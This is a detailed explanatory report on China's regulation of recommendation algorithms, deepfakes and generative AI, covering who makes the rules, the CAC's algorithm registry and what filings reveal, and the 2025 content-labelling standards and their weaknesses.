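# What China's rules on algorithms and generative AI reveal about the state's priorities

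## What are China's AI rules, who makes them, and what are they said to show?

Between 2021 and 2023 the Chinese government issued three binding sets of rules on artificial intelligence (AI), among the first in the world at national level. One governs recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. Another governs "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. The most recent governs generative AI services such as chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), an internet regulator whose core task is controlling online content, led the work on all three.

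Observers use these rules to argue about what the Party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) wants from AI, and whether Westerners who talk of an AI race with China have misread it. Those arguments are hard to judge without knowing what kind of rules these are and who helped shape them.

### Three sets of rules in two years

| Rules | Draft | Signed | Published | In force | Signatories |
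|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on algorithmic recommendation | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 4 January 2022 | 1 March 2022 | CAC; ministries of industry and public security; market regulator |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 11 December 2022 | 10 January 2023 | CAC; ministries of industry and public security |
| Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | CAC; ministries of industry, public security, science and education; economic planning commission; broadcasting regulator |

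Accounts of the rules disagree on dates because each set has several. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) uses the publication date, January 2022, for the first set. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, uses the signing date, a few days earlier. Officials signed the deep synthesis rules five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Sheehan calls particularly poor timing in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). But the public could not read the final rules until the Cyberspace Administration of China put its *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) online on 11 December, eleven days after ChatGPT's release.

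The recommendation rules cover more than news feeds. Article 2, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), includes algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter searches, or dispatch workers. Providers must promote "mainstream value orientations", let users switch recommendations off, and protect the pay and rest of workers whose shifts an algorithm sets. The text does not contain the words "artificial intelligence".

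The deep synthesis rules cover most of what people now call generative AI, including question-and-answer dialogue, so the CAC formally had rules for chatbots before ChatGPT arrived. Its officials decided that these were not enough. They had written the rules with deepfakes (realistic faked video or audio of real people) in mind, and, as Sheehan notes, the rules applied only to services delivered over the internet. A new draft followed in April 2023 and became the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 2, in AGORA's English text, applies the measures to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

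All three sets of rules refer to services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation". Such services must undergo a security assessment, and their providers must file details of the algorithm with the CAC. This test decides who carries the heavier duties. Its terms concern a service's influence on people and do not mention how capable the underlying model is.

Officials have kept adding to these rules. Measures on labelling synthetic content took effect in September 2025, and AI provisions in the Cybersecurity Law followed in January 2026 (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The law firm Latham & Watkins also lists measures on ethics review from March 2026. In April 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued rules for AI that imitates a human personality and keeps up an emotional exchange with its user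 (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Those rules took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*). China still had no single AI law when Prabhakar and colleagues last checked, on 15 August 2026, though the government had announced in June 2023 that it would start preparing a draft.

### The agencies and the rank of their rules

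The CAC is both a state and a Party body. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to an office that the State Council, China's cabinet, set up in 2011 inside the propaganda system to manage online content. In 2014 the leadership merged that office with the staff of a Party group on cybersecurity chaired by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary. Since 2018 the State Council has described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates" and has placed it directly under the Party's Central Committee. Zhuang Rongwen, its director when all three sets of rules came out, was also a deputy head of the Party's Central Propaganda Department. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) concludes that the Party side gives the CAC more political weight than an ordinary ministry.

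The CAC published the drafts of all three regulations under its own name, then brought in other agencies for the final versions. In Sheehan's account, this wins the agencies' support and gives the CAC more help enforcing the rules. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which handles telecoms, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, signed all three. The Ministry of Science and Technology had written early principles on AI ethics but did not sign the first two regulations. In 2023 it signed the Interim Measures, as did the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, so the signatories then included agencies with an interest in research and growth as well as the police and the censors.

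These texts are all rules that rank below national laws. China ranks its legal instruments by the authority that enacts them. According to the law firm Haldanes, national laws passed by the National People's Congress, the legislature, rank highest, followed by administrative regulations from the State Council and then "departmental rules" from ministries and agencies. China Justice Observer classifies both the recommendation and the deep synthesis provisions (2022) as departmental rules. These bind companies but must conform to all higher-ranking instruments.

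A rule's legal rank has practical effects, most visibly on penalties. The largest fine under the recommendation rules is 100,000 yuan, about 14,000 dollars. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi 1.2 billion dollars under three national laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Article 21 of the Interim Measures requires violations to be punished under those same laws first, so the CAC can penalize a company more heavily than the fines in the AI rules suggest. Where those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the fault and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

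For some years it was unclear whether the CAC could issue departmental rules. The Legislation Law reserved that power for ministries and other agencies of the State Council, and DigiChina noted that recent statutes mention the CAC separately from "State Council departments". The legislature amended the law in March 2023. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) explains that bodies "prescribed by national law" may now issue such rules too, and gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity. National laws also give powers to the CAC, so the amendment probably covers it. If so, a Party organ can write binding rules for private companies, under the same procedures as ministries.

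The Interim Measures require providers to improve the accuracy and diversity of their training data but give no number or test. Standards from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee overseen by the CAC, supply these details. TC260 adopted a national standard on security requirements for generative AI services on 25 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. It also publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks with recommended countermeasures, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, another law firm. The Framework is not binding, so it is weaker evidence than a departmental rule of what the state will enforce, though it may be better evidence of what Chinese experts worry about.

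### How a rule gets made

In two papers, Sheehan traces each provision in the finished texts back to its origin and develops a four-layer model he calls the "policy funnel". The top layer is real-world roots, which are an event or new technology that creates a problem and the economic and political conditions that limit the possible answers. The second is the worldview of Xi and the Party, which determines whether something counts as a problem and what sort. The third is the "world of ideas", where academics, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions. In the fourth, the Party and state bureaucracies turn some of those ideas into a text and fight over it.

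The recommendation rules show how these layers interact. In 2017 the news app Toutiao was using algorithms to choose which stories readers saw, and the Party considered this a threat to its ability to set the agenda. State media began to attack "algorithmic recommendation", and the bureaucracy took up the concern. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms in a Party policy document. Meanwhile, a magazine article about delivery apps setting routes and times that endangered couriers, which drew on years of work by Chinese labour sociologists, had gone viral in China. Within a year of the outcry, the CAC had added a provision on workers' rights to a text that had begun as a way to control the news.

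Sheehan warns that the layers are porous, with proposals moving back and forth between them. Still, most of the activity behind the AI rules took place in the two lower layers, which leads to the finding that has drawn the most notice, that Xi set the direction and left the details to others. In a 2018 speech, Xi called for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable (the Chinese word for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure"), and officials have worked towards that goal since. Sheehan gives several reasons for thinking that Xi went no further. State media did not describe Xi as directing the rules, as they often do with other policies. The texts lack the uncompromising quality of policies that Xi did manage closely, such as the "zero COVID" lockdowns. And many provisions can be traced to identifiable scholars and think tanks.

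The last of these is the strongest, since it rests on documents that anyone can compare. The silence of state media is weaker evidence. Xi chairs the Party commission that oversees the CAC, and as of August 2022, according to DigiChina, nobody had reported any of its meetings, so he could have intervened there without any public record. Sheehan's case also stops in early 2024, before AI became as central to Chinese economic policy as it is now. Still, the finding looks sound for the three founding sets of rules. It means that the texts are a compromise among officials, experts and firms who worked within limits Xi had set, so readers cannot assume that every clause reflects what he wanted.

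### Two claims, and what would test them

The first claim, that the rules show a state that wants AI it can control and predict, has plenty of evidence behind it. Article 7 of the deep synthesis rules, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), requires "safe and controllable" technical safeguards. Sheehan describes the Party as believing that a technology has to be tamed before it can be productive. But controlling what a chatbot tells the public is different from controlling an AI system that might escape its operators, and a state might care a great deal about the first and hardly at all about the second. Zou and Zhang read the Interim Measures as aimed above all at the safety and security of information content.

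The second claim is that Western analyses of an AI race between the United States and China assumed that Chinese developers faced no restraint, and so missed the evidence of these rules. Sheehan comes close to this in a 2023 paper, complaining that foreign commentators either dismiss the rules as meaningless, because Xi can ignore them at will, or use them as a political prop. But his example of the latter is Chuck Schumer, then leader of the US Senate, who called China's rule-making a "wake up call" and warned against letting a rival write the rules of the road, so Schumer plainly knew that China was regulating. Being wrong about why China regulates is different from assuming that it doesn't, and only the analyses themselves can show which mistake their writers made.

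The wording of the rules is the weakest evidence for the claim about control. Article 3 of the Interim Measures puts "equal emphasis on development and security", so either side can quote it. Changes between a draft and the final text are better evidence, because they show what officials gave up after others objected. The Library of Congress (2023) found that the final Interim Measures dropped a clause obliging chatbot providers to have users register their real identities, and DigiChina's comparison shows that the final recommendation rules dropped a ban on discriminatory user tags. Enforcement and trade-offs also matter. A government that delays a popular product, or accepts a weaker one, for the sake of control shows a preference that a preamble cannot. The limits of the rules are also relevant. A company can train a model of any size in its own laboratory, and the Interim Measures do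 not apply as long as the public has no access to it. That is hard to reconcile with a deep fear of uncontrollable machines, unless officials deal with the danger somewhere else.

The claim about race analyses needs a different check. An author writing before August 2021, when the CAC published its first draft, cannot have overlooked the rules. For later authors, the question is what they assumed about restraint in China and how much their argument depended on it. If compliance has slowed Chinese laboratories, leaving out the rules was a serious mistake. If it has delayed each product by only a few weeks, an author could have ignored the rules and still been right about the race.

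## How does the algorithm registry work, and what does it let the state see?

The algorithm registry (算法备案系统) is an online system where companies file details of certain algorithms with the CAC. The recommendation rules created it, and the later rules on deep synthesis and generative AI also use it. Regulators can hardly control or predict systems they know nothing about, so the contents of a filing are a fair test of how close the state has come to doing either.

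### A news app without an editor

In December 2016, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming told the business magazine Caijing that Toutiao, the company's news app and by then the most popular in China, was a neutral platform whose algorithm matched people with stories they liked. He said it needed no editor-in-chief and that it was not the company's job to teach users values. Later that month the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, responded with an editorial that, as Sheehan recounts, never mentioned Toutiao, arguing that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever.

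Over three days in September 2017, the newspaper's website ran three articles attacking recommendation algorithms for replacing human editors and so letting vulgar content spread, for shutting readers into an "information cocoon", and for harming the people who made the content. That December the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its default feed of social news with a channel promoting the Party's line. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, which people used for jokes. Zhang apologised in public.

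Some complaints concerned real harm, such as deceptive medical advertising, but Sheehan thinks the main motive was control over which stories people see. Since 1949 the Party had been able to hold someone responsible for giving a story prominence, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software. The order of events supports this reading, since the first editorial was about editors and the complaints about copyright and advertising came later.

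The CAC still had no general rule after punishing one company. In early 2019 it had an industry alliance set up a committee to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the committee drafted a voluntary pledge and technical requirements for news apps. In December 2019 the CAC issued broad rules on online content that required platforms to intervene manually in lists of trending topics. Those rules dealt with recommendation only in passing, and a year later the Central Committee called for dedicated measures on recommendation algorithms.

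### What the recommendation rules demand

The final text, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translate in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, clearly reflects the old quarrel with Toutiao. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". To put this into practice, Article 11 requires platforms to be able to intervene manually and to display suitable content on front pages, trending searches, topic lists and pop-up windows. Article 14 forbids them to manipulate those same lists to influence public opinion or evade supervision. Platforms must therefore edit trending lists to promote official values, but may not do so for their own ends.

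Users get rights similar to those in Europe. They can switch recommendations off and delete the tags that a platform has attached to them. If an algorithm has a major effect on their rights or interests, the provider must give them an explanation. Article 21 bans "unreasonable" price differences based on a customer's habits. These rules protect users from companies, but Sheehan points out that citizens get no equivalent protection from the Party-state.

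The provision on workers originated with "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a viral article that the magazine Renwu published in September 2020. It dealt with Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98 per cent of the food delivery market. Their algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic, and some died. Ele.me responded by adding a button that let customers offer to wait five more minutes, which many commentators dismissed as cosmetic. In July 2021 seven agencies told platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm" to set delivery times, and a month later the CAC's draft included what became Article 20, on pay, rest and the assignment of orders. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the provision was added because of the Renwu article.

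The state did not welcome pressure from the couriers themselves, and police often detained strike leaders in these years. Article 20 also has weaker legal backing than the registry. The rules themselves let officials fine a company that fails to file, but for breaches of the articles on workers, prices and mainstream values, Article 32 only refers officials to other laws and rules.

Four years after the rules took effect, the CAC was still working on the same problems. In January 2026 it issued a trial "negative list" of bad algorithmic practices in delivery, ride-hailing and online sales. By May, according to China Daily's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026), companies including Meituan and Didi had announced 63 changes. They had largely stopped fining riders for late deliveries, and they promised not to charge people different prices for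 the same product based on their spending records, a practice Article 21 had covered since 2022. The CAC complained that some platforms fixed only selected problems or waited for competitors to move first.

### Filing an algorithm, step by step

The idea of a registry may have come from several sources. Chinese agencies have long kept registries of things as varied as building projects and the colour of cars, and the CAC set one up for blockchain services in 2019. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a registry of algorithms in 2016, after a student died following a bogus treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. During the CAC's consultations, one expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its own agencies use.

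Only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people have to file. The rules do not define either property, and companies were at first unsure who was covered. Linklaters' *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed* reports that the first filings came from 24 companies, all with consumer services, and included one for an app that recommends parenting tips.

A provider must file within ten working days of starting its service. The CAC or its provincial office then has thirty working days to check that the papers are complete, after which it issues a number that the company must display in its app or on its website. On paper, a company can therefore launch first and file afterwards. The number "does not represent recognition by the regulator", according to Pandaily's *Chinese Cyberspace Watchdog Releases Filing List of Information Service Algorithms*. Generative AI services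 go through a separate and much more demanding procedure before launch.

The CAC put a user manual for the system online in February 2022, with screenshots of the forms. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, used it to work out what companies hand over in private. The newsletter Pekingnology, in *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, had gone through it field by field a few months earlier. With some details from later official documents, the procedure runs like this:

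1. The company identifies itself with its business licence and the identity papers of its legal representative. It also names an "algorithm responsible person", proves that this person works there, and submits a letter of commitment.
2. It describes the product, including how a user reaches each function that depends on the algorithm, and reports the number of monthly active users.
3. It enters the algorithm's type, name, version, launch date and field of use. It uploads two documents, a security self-assessment and the text it proposes to make public.
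4. It describes the algorithm in up to 200 characters, picks a use from a menu, and states whether the input includes biometric or identity data. There are fields for the names and sources of training datasets, both open-source and self-built.
5. It completes pages on "algorithm strategy" and on risks and their prevention. The manual gives the titles of these pages but no screenshots.

It is unclear how much the CAC learns from the fourth step. Sheehan and Du treat the list of datasets as a requirement, and as one of the main things the CAC learns that the public does not. But Pekingnology noticed that the form marks the whole training data section as optional. The form may have changed between the two readings. If it did not, a company could file a recommendation algorithm without telling the CAC anything about the data used to train it.

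The self-assessment is potentially the most informative document in the filing. In 2022 Sheehan and Du could only guess at its contents, and thought it might be anything from cursory to comprehensive. The CAC's templates have since become available, and Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, compare them. There are seven, one for each type of algorithm. All of them cover risk mitigation and users' rights, and the rest varies:

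| Type of algorithm | Further topics in the self-assessment |
|---|---|
| Personalised recommendation, search, ranking | Content controls; diversity of content |
| Content filtering | Content controls |
| Dispatch and scheduling | Evaluation of decisions; model security |
| Generative AI offered to the public | Content controls; model security; data security |
| Generative AI supplied to other companies | Model security; data security |

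Five of the seven templates have a section on content controls. The templates for feeds, search and rankings have no section on the security of the model, so the assessment of these services mostly concerns what people see. The templates are also more specific than a regulator would need just to keep a contact list, but each company writes the assessment of its own product.

### What the public sees: the case of Douyin

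In August 2022 the CAC published its first list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), with thirty algorithms. Seventeen of them personalise recommendations. The others search, rank, dispatch couriers and parcels, or generate content, and one Baidu algorithm finds and removes illegal posts. Each entry gives the algorithm's name and type, the company, the product, a sentence or two on its purpose, and the filing number.

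Entry 17 on the list is the recommendation algorithm of Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app and the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The entry covers three products, including the news app Toutiao. According to the list, the algorithm recommends articles, videos, goods and services based on what users have clicked, watched, liked, shared or disliked.

A longer public description, which Pekingnology translated, explains how the system works. It collects data on a user's device, location and behaviour and selects candidates from a pool of content. A deep-learning model estimates how likely the user is to interact with each item. The system then applies "sorting, scattering, intervention" and other mechanisms before it recommends anything, and feeds the user's reaction back into the model. To avoid an "information cocoon", it mixes in some categories that the user seldom watches and some random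 items. ByteDance was responding to the *People's Daily*, which had used that phrase in 2017.

The word "intervention" in that description is the important one for anyone interested in political control, but the description gives no details about who intervenes, how often or on what grounds. Sheehan and Du report that Weibo's entry for its trending list describes a formula that adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussions and shares, then multiplies the sum by an "interaction rate coefficient". They observe that an outsider could have guessed this much. The formula also has no term for the manual intervention that Article 11 requires. Tencent's entry for its news rankings does mention "intervention strategies", but gives no further detail.

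Officials, too, seem to have found that the public entries gave too little detail. In March 2025, Douyin opened a website to explain its algorithm, amid what TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) describes as government pressure. The site gave more detail than the registry had. According to Pandaily's *China's Next Wave*, it named the types of model in use and gave a scoring rule in which a video's priority is the probability that a user will take some action multiplied by the value Douyin assigns to that action. MLex (2025) reported that in August the internet regulator in Beijing ordered Douyin, Weibo, Meituan and other platforms to publish the principles of their algorithms. Article 16 had required companies to do so since March 2022.

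### What the CAC learns

The manual has no field for code or for a trained model, and Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies were handing either over. Caixin's *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022) likewise described the CAC as requiring only basic information for the time being. Some observers thought otherwise when the first list appeared. Interconnected's *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have* called it the first time a major regulator had "gained access to the algorithms", and argued that the CAC must now in effect hold TikTok's as well. Article 28 obliges companies to give technical and data support during inspections, so officials might still be able to get code that way.

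Officials may not have been able to use this information. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* account of an early meeting with ByteDance, at which CAC officials understood so little of the technology that the company's staff resorted to metaphors and simplified language. This was only one meeting, however, and the CAC has had years to hire and learn since.

Companies register individual algorithms rather than whole apps. Sheehan reports that some had to make more than five filings for a single app, with separate ones for functions such as recommendation and content filtering, while ByteDance's entry 17 covers one algorithm used in three apps. Sheehan takes the registry's design as a sign that Chinese regulators believe they must understand, and perhaps intervene in, individual algorithms. That seems right about their ambition, but several algorithms jointly shape a user's feed, and separate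 filings may not show an official how they interact.

### The Chinese and UK registers compared

Pi and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on the registry so far. They compared it with the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which government bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. They read the public rules, guidance and templates for both systems (17 documents for China and nine for the UK) and analysed the published entries. They examined each register's purpose and legal basis, whom it covers, what information it demands, and how it publishes and updates that information.

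China's register covers companies, while the UK's covers the state's own algorithms. By November 2025 the Chinese register held 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, while the UK's had about eighty. The UK publishes full records on a searchable website, including the data behind a tool and its known risks, but nobody checks them and there is no penalty for leaving them out of date. The record for one police tool for predicting domestic abuse lists 46 risk factors and includes a promise of an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the assessment had not appeared, and the record did not show that the police had put the tool on hold. China collects far more than it publishes. It releases short summaries in batches of Word documents, which researchers have to download and combine.

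For the algorithms it was originally built to cover, China's register is less strict than the pre-market approval system that Pi and colleagues conclude it is. The rules let companies file after launch, and the researchers' own comparison describes the review of ordinary algorithm filings as a procedural check through the online system. Only the separate track for large generative models involves substantive testing. Some app stores now refuse new apps that lack a filing number, which can keep a product off the market. This makes filing compulsory, but it doesn't make the review more thorough.

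The other main finding, that even poor entries become useful in bulk, is more persuasive. The register shows which companies are active and in what line of business. Tencent leads with 33 entries and ByteDance follows with 23, while three-quarters of the organisations have only one. Nearly nine entries in ten now concern generative AI, although the system was designed for news feeds. DeepSeek, the AI company whose model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had been on the register since June 2024. The totals call for some caution because local governments pay companies to register, which gives firms a reason to file that is unrelated to risk. Shenzhen has offered up to a million yuan per algorithm.

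The study relies on public documents and acknowledges that it could not observe how, or how well, regulators verify a filing, so it can't settle how well officials understand what they receive. The available evidence suggests that the registry mainly records who is answerable. Each filing gives the CAC a named person, a signed commitment, a description of the product and its audience, and the company's own account of its risks. This may be enough to address the worry that Toutiao provoked, which was that the Party had lost the editor it could hold responsible. The "algorithm responsible person" is a fair substitute. The file would be much less useful to an official who wanted to predict what a recommendation model will do next.

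Sheehan and Du warn against dismissing the system for that reason. China's early attempts to control the internet and social media also looked clumsy, and many people called them futile, but officials learned how the industry worked and gradually tightened the controls. The registry has already partly followed the same course, as later rules added new types of algorithm and new documents to it.

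## What do the deep-synthesis and labelling rules require?

The deep synthesis provisions of 2022 extended the registry to companies that supply the technology behind other firms' apps, and introduced duties that the recommendation rules had barely addressed. Providers must identify their users, remind users to get consent from anyone they imitate, and label what their tools make. In 2025 officials turned the labelling duty into a technical system that covers a file from the app that generates it to the platform that shows it to the public.

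### From face swaps to "deep synthesis"

The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who, in late 2017, used AI to put the faces of female celebrities onto performers in pornographic films. Deepfakes became widely known in China in February 2019, when a user called "Face Change Bro" replaced one actress with another in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral and set off arguments about copyright, actors' incomes and ethics. The user took it down and apologised within two days.

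Sheehan recounts that lawmakers reacted quickly. In April 2019 a subcommittee of the legislature, prompted by ministries it did not name, proposed a Civil Code clause against using "information technology fabrication" to violate people's rights in their own likeness. In August the face-swapping app Zao came out, and within days it became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store. Critics worried about privacy and misinformation. By November the CAC and two other agencies had issued rules on online audio and video that banned using deep learning for fake news and required conspicuous labels on faked recordings. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab notes in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) that these rules gave no technical standard for "conspicuous".

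The first public complaints about deepfakes concerned the use of other people's faces, and the ban on fake news came nine months later. The recommendation rules had developed in the opposite order, starting with the Party's worry about news and later adding protection for couriers.

By this time face-swapping was also a business and a hobby. *Huanlian, or changing faces* (2021) describes enthusiasts on the video site Bilibili and formal and informal markets for deepfakes. Tencent, which owns WeChat as well as film, streaming and games businesses, had a lot to lose from a harsh rule. In May 2020 its in-house think tank argued in a report that it was "amateur and unscientific" to call all AI-generated media deepfakes, and proposed the term "deep synthesis" instead. The think tank acknowledged the risks of fraud and election interference but asked governments not to rush. Tencent likewise urged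 regulators to "be prudent" in a white paper that Hao (2020) covered in *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good*.

The think tank even applied its new term to existing law. The title of Tencent Research Institute's *“AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典* (2020) describes "AI deep synthesis" as entering the Civil Code for the first time, although the clause Sheehan quotes refers to fabrication.

Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before Tencent's report. The Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it asked for rules in December 2020. But the CAC's draft of January 2022 used Tencent's term, and the final provisions do not contain the word "deepfake". Nobody outside the process knows how the term came to change. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may have picked up a term already in circulation.

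Tencent very probably supplied the name "deep synthesis", but its influence on the duties is much harder to find. The provisions kept the 2019 ban on fake news and the 2019 labelling requirement, and added many more duties. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's report may even have backfired. To show how useful the technology was, Tencent had described many applications besides face swaps, and the CAC adopted a similarly broad definition that includes written text and image enhancement, though officials may have planned a broad rule anyway. On this evidence, a large company could change how officials described a technology, and perhaps soften their tone, but could not stop them from regulating it.

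### Whom the duties protect

Many of the duties protect the state's control over information. Article 4, in AGORA's English text, requires services to keep to "the correct political direction". Article 6 forbids anyone to use the technology to harm the nation's image, and forbids providers and users to make or spread fake news, a term the text does not define. Providers must review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, by software or by hand. They must keep a library of features that identify illegal and "negative" content, act against users who produce it, and report it to the authorities. If a false story spreads, they must also take steps to refute it. Services that meet the public-opinion test must file with the registry, and app stores must check these filings and remove apps that break the rules.

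The rules give individuals less protection. When a tool can edit faces or voices, its provider must prompt users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent, but the provision does not require the provider to check that they did. People can complain through a channel that every provider must set up, and the Civil Code gives them some protection against fakes of their likeness. Article 15 combines individual and state interests by requiring a security assessment both for tools that generate faces or voices and for tools whose output might involve national security or "the nation's image".

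Providers must verify users through a phone number, an identity card number or a similar credential, and may not let unverified users publish. This real-name duty helps the victim of a faked video, who could otherwise do little against an anonymous forger, and equally helps the police find someone who has mocked an official.

A case from March 2025 shows how the two purposes overlap. According to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, a user surnamed Xu had an AI app write a story about a top celebrity who lost a fortune gambling abroad. Many readers assumed this was the singer Jay Chou, whose management company denied it the next day. Four days after Xu generated the story, the police announced that they had identified its author and imposed eight days of detention for disturbing public order. The police action also benefited Chou's reputation.

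Labels also serve two purposes. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label on content that might mislead the public, such as voice imitations, face swaps and realistic virtual scenes. It also covers chatbots, though the CAC soon wrote separate rules for them. Article 16 requires a hidden technical mark that doesn't interfere with use, and Article 18 forbids anyone to remove either kind. The visible label warns viewers not to trust a video, while the hidden mark is mainly useful to platforms and officials.

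The state does not seem to apply these rules to itself. The Jamestown Foundation's *Deepfakes with Chinese Characteristics* argues that they do not appear to bind influence operations by groups tied to the Chinese government. It links one such operation, Spamouflage, to the Ministry of Public Security, which co-signed the provisions and helps enforce them. The provisions do not exempt the ministry, since Article 6 covers "any organization or individual". If Jamestown is right about the link, the ban on fake news is more about controlling who may deceive the public than about preventing deception.

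### One video, from the app to the feed

The 2022 provisions did not specify how large a label should be or what a hidden mark should contain. Meanwhile, fakes became more convincing and spread further. During the National Day holiday in 2024, videos imitating the voice of Lei Jun, head of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, people shared an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble as if it were a news photograph.

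Four agencies, led by the CAC, responded in March 2025 by issuing the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. A mandatory national standard, which Geopolitechs translates in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, specifies the labels' measurements. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. A vertical video of a flood that never happened, 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high, can illustrate how they work.

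The first check happens when a developer submits an app. The app store must ask whether the app generates content and, if so, examine the developer's labelling documents. When a user later signs in and requests a video of a flood, the app generates the video and adds two labels.

The visible label on a video is a line of text that must mention AI and say that the content is "generated" or "synthesised". It must appear at an edge or corner of the opening frame for at least two seconds at normal speed. The height of the characters must be at least 5 per cent of the frame's shorter side, or 54 pixels if that side is 1,080 pixels. Sound files may use the rhythm short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI", instead of a spoken notice.

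The hidden label is in the metadata, the descriptive information stored inside the file. It is a field named "AIGC" (AI-generated content) that contains a code for how certain the AI origin is, the provider's name or code, and a unique number for this video. The provider may add a digital signature, which makes tampering easier to detect. It may also embed a watermark in the picture itself, but the standard does not require one.

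If the user downloads the video, the file must include the visible label. Users can ask for a copy without it, for instance to use the footage in an advertisement. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling the video. It must then record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months. As Qian points out, the exemption covers only the visible label, so the metadata must stay.

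Finally the user uploads the video to a platform such as Douyin and must declare that AI made it. The platform has to look for itself as well, and what it tells viewers depends on what it finds:

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Code in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label that identifies the video as generated | This is AI-generated | 1 |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | This may be AI-generated | 2 |
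| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | This is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

In each case the platform adds its own name and a second number to the metadata. The recommendation rules had imposed a simpler version of this duty since March 2022, requiring platforms to label unmarked synthetic content before passing it on. Douyin introduced visible and metadata labels on the day the new measures took effect, according to MLex's *Douyin, WeChat among major Chinese platforms to roll out AI labels* (2025).

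### What a label lets officials trace

A CAC official told reporters that the measures should make clear which content AI generated, who generated it and where it came from. The metadata marks content as AI-generated and names the app's provider and the platform, but not the user. To identify the user, officials would have to take the video's number to the provider, which keeps logs and has verified its users' identities. The measures also direct providers to share labelling information to help fight crime.

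Labelling and tracing happen after a video has been made, so they do not make a model's next output easier to predict. The duty to review prompts and outputs does more to achieve that. Traceability may make users' behaviour more predictable, since people who know that a video can be traced to their identity card have a reason to be careful. Police could already trace people before the labels were required, and had identified Xu almost six months before the measures took effect. Labels could make tracing faster and easier to apply to very large numbers of files.

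### How easily the trail breaks

The metadata can be lost by accident. Qian lists screenshots, format conversion, editing software and re-uploading to another platform among the possible causes. Signing the metadata doesn't help if the whole field is removed. People who want to remove labels deliberately can use free tools on the code-sharing site GitHub or paid services on the shopping site Taobao. Some AI companies also have watermark removers that can delete the companies' own visible labels.

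Watermarks in the picture itself would survive a screenshot more often, though strong compression or regenerating the image with another model can also destroy them. The CAC considered making them compulsory and decided against it. According to the official explanation, which Geopolitechs translates, watermarks remain technically difficult and might raise companies' costs, so the agencies chose cheaper methods. This is better evidence of business influence than Tencent's success with a name, because officials knowingly accepted a weaker way of tracing content to save companies money.

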